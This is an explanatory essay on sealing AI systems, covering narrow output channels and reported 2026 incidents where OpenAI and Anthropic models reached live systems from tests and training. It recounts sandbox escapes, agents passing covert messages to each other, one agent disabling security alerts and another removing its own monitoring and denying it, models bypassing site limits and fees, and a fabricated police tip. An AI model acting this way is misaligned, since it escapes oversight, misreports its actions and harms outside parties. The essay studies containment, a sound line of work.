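A sealed system with a small output would be useless for booking flights, but some valuable results are short. The table lists a few possible outputs, their sizes and how people could check them. The computer program's size is calculated at 40 characters a line and eight bits a character.

| Task | Output | Size | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a mathematical conjecture | "Proved" or "not proved" | 1 bit | A separate program checks the proof |
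| Forecast an event | A whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | Compare many forecasts with what happened |
| Choose a drug candidate | One compound from a library of a million | 20 bits | Test it in the laboratory |
| Design a new protein | A chain of 100 amino acids | 432 bits | Make it and test it |
| Write a computer program | 1,000 lines of code | 320,000 bits | Read it and run tests |

Proofs suit a sealed system best. A proof may run to thousands of pages, but if the AI writes it in a formal language, a small program inside the seal can check it, and only the verdict has to leave. The people outside have to trust the checker, but they don't have to trust the AI or understand the argument. A clever system might still find a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof. Mathematicians would also lose the explanation, which is much of what they value in a proof.

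A list of molecules carries more risk, especially when the system has many to choose from. Choosing from an existing library gives it little freedom, and chemists already know something about each compound. But a new protein of 100 amino acids is one of 20¹⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Laboratory tests can show that the protein attacks a tumour but not that it does nothing else, so buyers have to trust that the system didn't design it to cause harm.

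Forecasts need very few bits, although they can alter the events they describe. They are hard to sell because buyers cannot judge a single forecast. If the system gives a bank a 13 per cent chance of failing and the bank survives, the forecast might have been excellent or worthless. A sealed forecaster would need a track record of hundreds of cases before a bank regulator could sensibly pay more for it than for a human analyst, whereas a connected agent could explain its reasoning on the first day.

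The largest loss for a developer who allows only a narrow output channel is software, one of the most profitable uses of AI. The channel has to exclude programs because a useful one is thousands of times longer than a forecast and can contain hidden instructions.

### AI on closed government networks

Governments already run AI systems without an internet connection. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and in June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude models for customers who work with classified material.

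These systems show that a large model can be valuable to customers without live access to the web. They are not evidence that anyone will pay for a narrow output channel, because the isolation protects secret documents and does not limit how much text the analysts inside can request. Microsoft's version could read the agencies' files but could not be trained on them, because information that entered the model might later reach people without permission to see it.

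The agencies put up with the drawbacks of isolation because a leak would hurt them directly. A private company that seals a dangerous AI bears all of those drawbacks, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### What one careful developer gains

That difference is the main difficulty for a developer who wants to seal its system while its rivals stay connected. Babcock and colleagues expected a careful team to fall behind in a race if it used heavy containment. Isolation also does nothing about the systems other companies build.

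A developer that seals its own system reduces the total risk a little. Suppose five companies each run a connected system that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent. If one company seals its system perfectly, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. Part of that gain disappears if the company's customers move to its rivals, who then have more money and run more agents.

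In 2012, Karnofsky responded to the objection that someone would build an agent to gain power over others, however safe the available tools were. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore any theory of how to build safe agents, and that the right response was security to stop people from launching dangerous ones. On this argument, safety depends on a rule that binds everyone, so a careful developer's best contribution might be to show lawmakers that a safer product works well enough to be required by law.

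Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of that part of his essay, argued over whether such restraint was possible. One compared agents with the atomic bomb and thought that people would inevitably build anything they could imagine. Another replied that nobody was known to have built a cobalt bomb, a weapon designed to spread lasting radioactivity. But the same commenter added that such weapons require huge facilities and political support, whereas an agent might require only know-how and a fast enough computer. That contrast has weakened for the most capable agents, because training them now takes hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, which governments could find and regulate. Turning a finished tool into an agent still takes few resources, so a rule would also have to control who can get the tools.

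A careful developer could also sell its predictor to rivals as a guardrail. Companies with connected agents need some way to check what those agents are about to do, and the more agents they ran, the more a trustworthy predictor would be worth to them. The guardrail cannot stay in a locked room where data arrives on a daily disk, because it has to see each proposed action as it comes up. Its output could still be limited to a single bit, meaning "allow" or "block".

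## How well has isolation held when AI companies used it?

Companies that sell connected agents still try to isolate them during training and testing, when their behaviour is least certain. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which models reached real websites and computer systems from inside tests or training runs. In some cases a model got past a barrier, and in others there was no barrier because someone had misconfigured the test. In the rest, the testers had connected the model on purpose and it misused the connection.

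A stronger sandbox helps only if the model would have broken out of a weaker one. If the barrier is missing, someone has to notice before the test starts. If the model is allowed online, safety depends on how it behaves and whether anyone can stop it in time. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to look for and what to publish, so there may be unreported incidents.

### Barriers that models got past

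In July 2026, OpenAI models that should have stayed inside a controlled test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Business Standard reports that OpenAI was running the models without their usual safety guardrails because it expected the sandbox to contain them. Without those guardrails, the sandbox's failure did more damage than it might have otherwise.

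Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had found an unintended way to leave messages for one another before the breach. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios adds that Meta's models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer. It said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

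On 20 September, a research model reached an outside chatbot during a training run that should have had no internet access. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer responded three minutes later. But the model carried on for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training and suspended the training of its most capable models.

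Monitoring therefore worked much better than the shutdown. A 12-minute alert could limit a long attack, but only if staff or software acted on it quickly.

OpenAI traced the September incident to a configuration error that left a gap in a barrier that otherwise blocked the model. The model had to find the gap to get out, so the incident was more like the July break-out than a test that someone left connected.

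Earlier in the year, Anthropic's testers had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. It reached the internet and e-mailed the researcher in charge. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, it then went beyond its instructions by posting details of what it had done on several obscure public websites. The test exposed a weakness that Anthropic could fix, but it also gave the model a chance to act on the real internet, a problem with testing containers that Babcock and colleagues had foreseen.

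### Barriers that were never there

The Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests built with an outside partner. The models should have been working in a closed simulation. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months had passed before anyone noticed.

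Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected because of a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. The models therefore didn't have to break through any barrier to get online. A tester could probably have discovered the connection by trying to open a web page from inside. Telling a model that it is offline may also make it less careful if it believes that the systems it attacks are imaginary.

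Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had affected real systems, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. This rate depends on how many tests contained the error and how often a model looked beyond its intended target. It does not measure how well a sandbox holds, because these tests lacked a working one.

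On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident after searching 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same partner. A misunderstanding between two organisations can affect every test they run together, even if each organisation is secure on its own.

In a similar case, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test in which they should have attacked only a fictional target. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real one, and the test had been connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI stressed that this had not involved a sophisticated escape.

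The false information given to the models explains some of what they did, but Anthropic did not treat it as a complete excuse. It also blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one model stopped its attack when it realised that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. The false information therefore can't fully explain the other models' errors.

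Axios also concluded that both companies' models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests and showed no sign of having goals of their own. Their behavior resembles that of the imaginary AI that attacks a real server only to raise its score in *Super Mario Brothers*.

### Access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its security tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately from the misconfigured tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said it had found no real-world harm and that the model did not escape its sandbox.

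A better sandbox would have made no difference, because the model used a connection that its testers wanted it to have. They had limited what it was allowed to do online, and it ignored those limits. The incident is evidence of how well the model follows rules, not of whether a barrier can contain it.

Anthropic then widened its review from security tests to other work that used the web, and on 9 October it published more cases. Its models had run commands on a university's server, obtained public records without paying the required fee, and submitted forms on live websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company judged these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and said it had found minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

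Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Some of the form submissions were closer to accidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

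Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone near a street named on the page. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic thought the model was inventing sample text and did not intend to deceive anyone.

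The police department's system marked the tip as spam and never passed it on to the unit that handles live information. The tip arrived on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and objected to an AI system presenting something it had made up as a witness's memory.

A web form is an output channel, and a few sentences typed into the right one can send police officers to someone's door. The model could have done harm without access to the department's computers if a reader had believed its message. A spam filter stopped the message before it reached anyone who might have believed it.

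### Anthropic takes its evaluations offline

Anthropic had already paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. On 9 October the company extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The ban will last until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

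Some public evaluations require the live web, so Anthropic dropped them or moved them offline. It also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In the company's tests, the new tools blocked every incident it had reported, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is a useful minimum, but a filter built with known cases in mind should catch those cases. It might do much worse on new kinds of behaviour.

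Anthropic is also removing or repairing training environments that reward a model for getting around the limits on its tools. Isolation does not remove these rewards, and a model that earns them in training is likely to try the same thing later on a real website.

The ban covers evaluations, but at least one incident happened outside them. A company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model obtained a state agency's data without paying. Anthropic is still reviewing how its staff use agents and how its training environments behave, and has promised to report its findings.

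### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the chatbot incident. On 23 October it announced that it would train them without internet access. Engadget reports that the rule will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not explain which improvements would be enough.

The agents now train offline, where searches return saved and indexed web pages. An agent that has to find a museum's opening hours can search the index and read the stored page, but it cannot fetch a page that nobody saved or send anything to the museum. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

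OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of isolation behind this copy of the web: a sandbox, a virtual machine and an outer barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Babcock and colleagues had proposed nesting barriers like this.

OpenAI now requires the boundary to hold even if agents make "sustained, sophisticated attempts" to cross it, EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports. Before July, the company relied on a sandbox that was adequate for a model that didn't try hard to leave. Containment researchers since Lampson have assumed, as OpenAI now does, that the system will try to escape.

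A saved web page is a limited substitute for a live one because its prices and stock never change, and submitting a form does nothing unless engineers have built a simulated site to receive it. Nobody yet knows how models trained this way will compare with models trained with access to the open internet.

Offline training might also make an agent careless on real sites, because nothing it did in the copy caused real damage. The tests with outside partners showed that a model can attack a real system it mistakes for part of an exercise. Developers could reduce this risk by penalising harmful actions in the copy as if they were real, but they would first have to recognise those actions.

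### What OpenAI found when it attacked its own system

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, none of which are meant to give a model access to the web. Engineers use metrics to see whether a training run is going well and logs to reconstruct what happened. Authentication checks who is trying to use the system.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environments (red-teaming). They found flaws in "almost every one" of the services it had kept, and these flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. The agents also found previously unknown software faults and ways out of the virtual machines. Some could signal to other agents on the same hardware, even though the system should have kept them separate. In 1973, Lampson described programs that communicate through a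 shared machine, and Guillotine gives the model its own processor cores partly to prevent this.

OpenAI's summary of the exercise is more reassuring. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is hard to exploit or that the monitors would notice. The monitors could also see the September model, yet it stayed online for more than two hours.

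The company repaired the faults, tightened its network restrictions and added checks for agents that try to collaborate in secret. It also contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, a far larger search than a human security team could carry out.

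Even a search of that size finds only faults that the attacking agents can recognise. OpenAI uses its strongest models as attackers, but a frontier training run is meant to produce a stronger one. By the end of the run, the model being trained might be able to find a flaw that the attackers missed. OpenAI accepts that future models may discover unknown weaknesses, and it has reserved computing power to keep looking for them. It has also made these attacks part of its safety cases, the written arguments it uses to decide whether a training run can go ahead.

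OpenAI said on 18 November that it was still training frontier models without live internet access. It had also concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Should companies go as far as an air gap?

OpenAI's researchers still control experiments remotely, so signals pass between their computers and the training cluster, which means the cluster is not air-gapped. Kitson reports that the company thinks complete isolation is not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

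Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that real separation would mean moving research teams into the data centres, in places such as Iowa. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, he thought this would be a very large burden and was unsure that the gain in security would justify it for a company acting alone.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer made a related point in September, in reply to people who kept asking why the company didn't just unplug its models. Training runs draw on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments in which models learn. If a researcher has to correct an environment five times before it works, that might take an afternoon with remote access, but it takes a working week if a courier carries changes into the building once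 a day.

An air gap could make emergencies harder to manage too. A one-way link could carry alerts out of the building, but nobody outside could send back a command to stop the model, so someone would have to be on site at all hours to do it.

The best evidence for an air gap comes from OpenAI's own red-teaming. The company kept only the connections it thought it needed, and the testers found exploitable flaws in nearly all of them. Engineers can fix these flaws, but new software introduces others. Without a physical connection, a wrong setting cannot put a model online, and an inspector can check for a cable more easily than for a mistake in thousands of lines of configuration. An air gap would probably have prevented both the July break-in and the September incident.

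It would not have stopped the institute's model from misusing a connection the testers had chosen to provide, and it would not stop agents inside a cluster from signalling to one another.

Adler's doubt is partly about one company acting alone. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, a careful company would lose less ground to its rivals, although research would still slow for all of them. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is one model for such a requirement.

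A company could also start with the work that is most dangerous and easiest to isolate. A security test of a model without its usual safeguards needs a fixed set of targets and a small team, perhaps for a few days. Running it in a closed room would cost far less than air-gapping a training run that thousands of people use. The July break-in and the incidents with outside partners all began in tests of this kind.

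### The products stay online

The October decisions apply to training and internal testing. OpenAI's Dots still browse the web for customers, and its coding agent Codex works on people's own computers. A model trained in an offline copy of the web can therefore use the live web after its release.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees and release to the public. During research, the company is least sure of the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend), so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. OpenAI requires a safety review before each step and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet the company's standards.

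This order makes sense if the model's behavior in the earlier stages predicts its behavior later. It may not, because a model that behaves well in a stored copy of the web has not yet dealt with live sites and strangers who try to mislead it. The incidents in security tests are weak evidence of how often products fail, since the tested models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. But the false police tip came from Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale, during a task that had nothing to do with hacking.

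Monitoring matters more once isolation is removed, but it has had problems too. Clubic reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary programming work for its staff. One switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitoring software and then denied doing so. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had taken routine programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

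OpenAI's offline training cuts the model off from the outside world more thoroughly than Finch did with the Machine in *Person of Interest*. But it lets the model write, program and act at length inside the copy, because customers will pay for those skills. The counterfactual oracle has a much narrower task. A commercial agent is neither cut off from the outside world nor limited to a narrow task.

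| | The Machine | Counterfactual oracle | OpenAI's offline training, October 2026 | Commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Live feeds from cameras, phones and e-mail, with the ability to write files and make calls | None, if the box works as assumed | A stored copy of the web, with researchers in control from a distance | The live internet and the user's apps |
| Output | A nine-digit number | An answer that a machine can later score | Text, code and actions inside the copy | Text, code and actions on real systems |
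| Memory | Deleted every night, until the Machine hires typists to restore it | Shut down before people read an answer, and learns only from hidden ones | Training changes the model's weights for good | Varies by product, and its changes to files and accounts remain |
| Goals | To identify people in danger and, later, to protect itself | Accuracy on answers that nobody reads | To complete training tasks that earn a reward | To complete the user's task |
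| Who reads the result | Finch and Reese, or government agencies | An automatic scorer for hidden answers, and the users for the rest | Graders, monitoring systems and researchers | The customer, often after the agent has acted |
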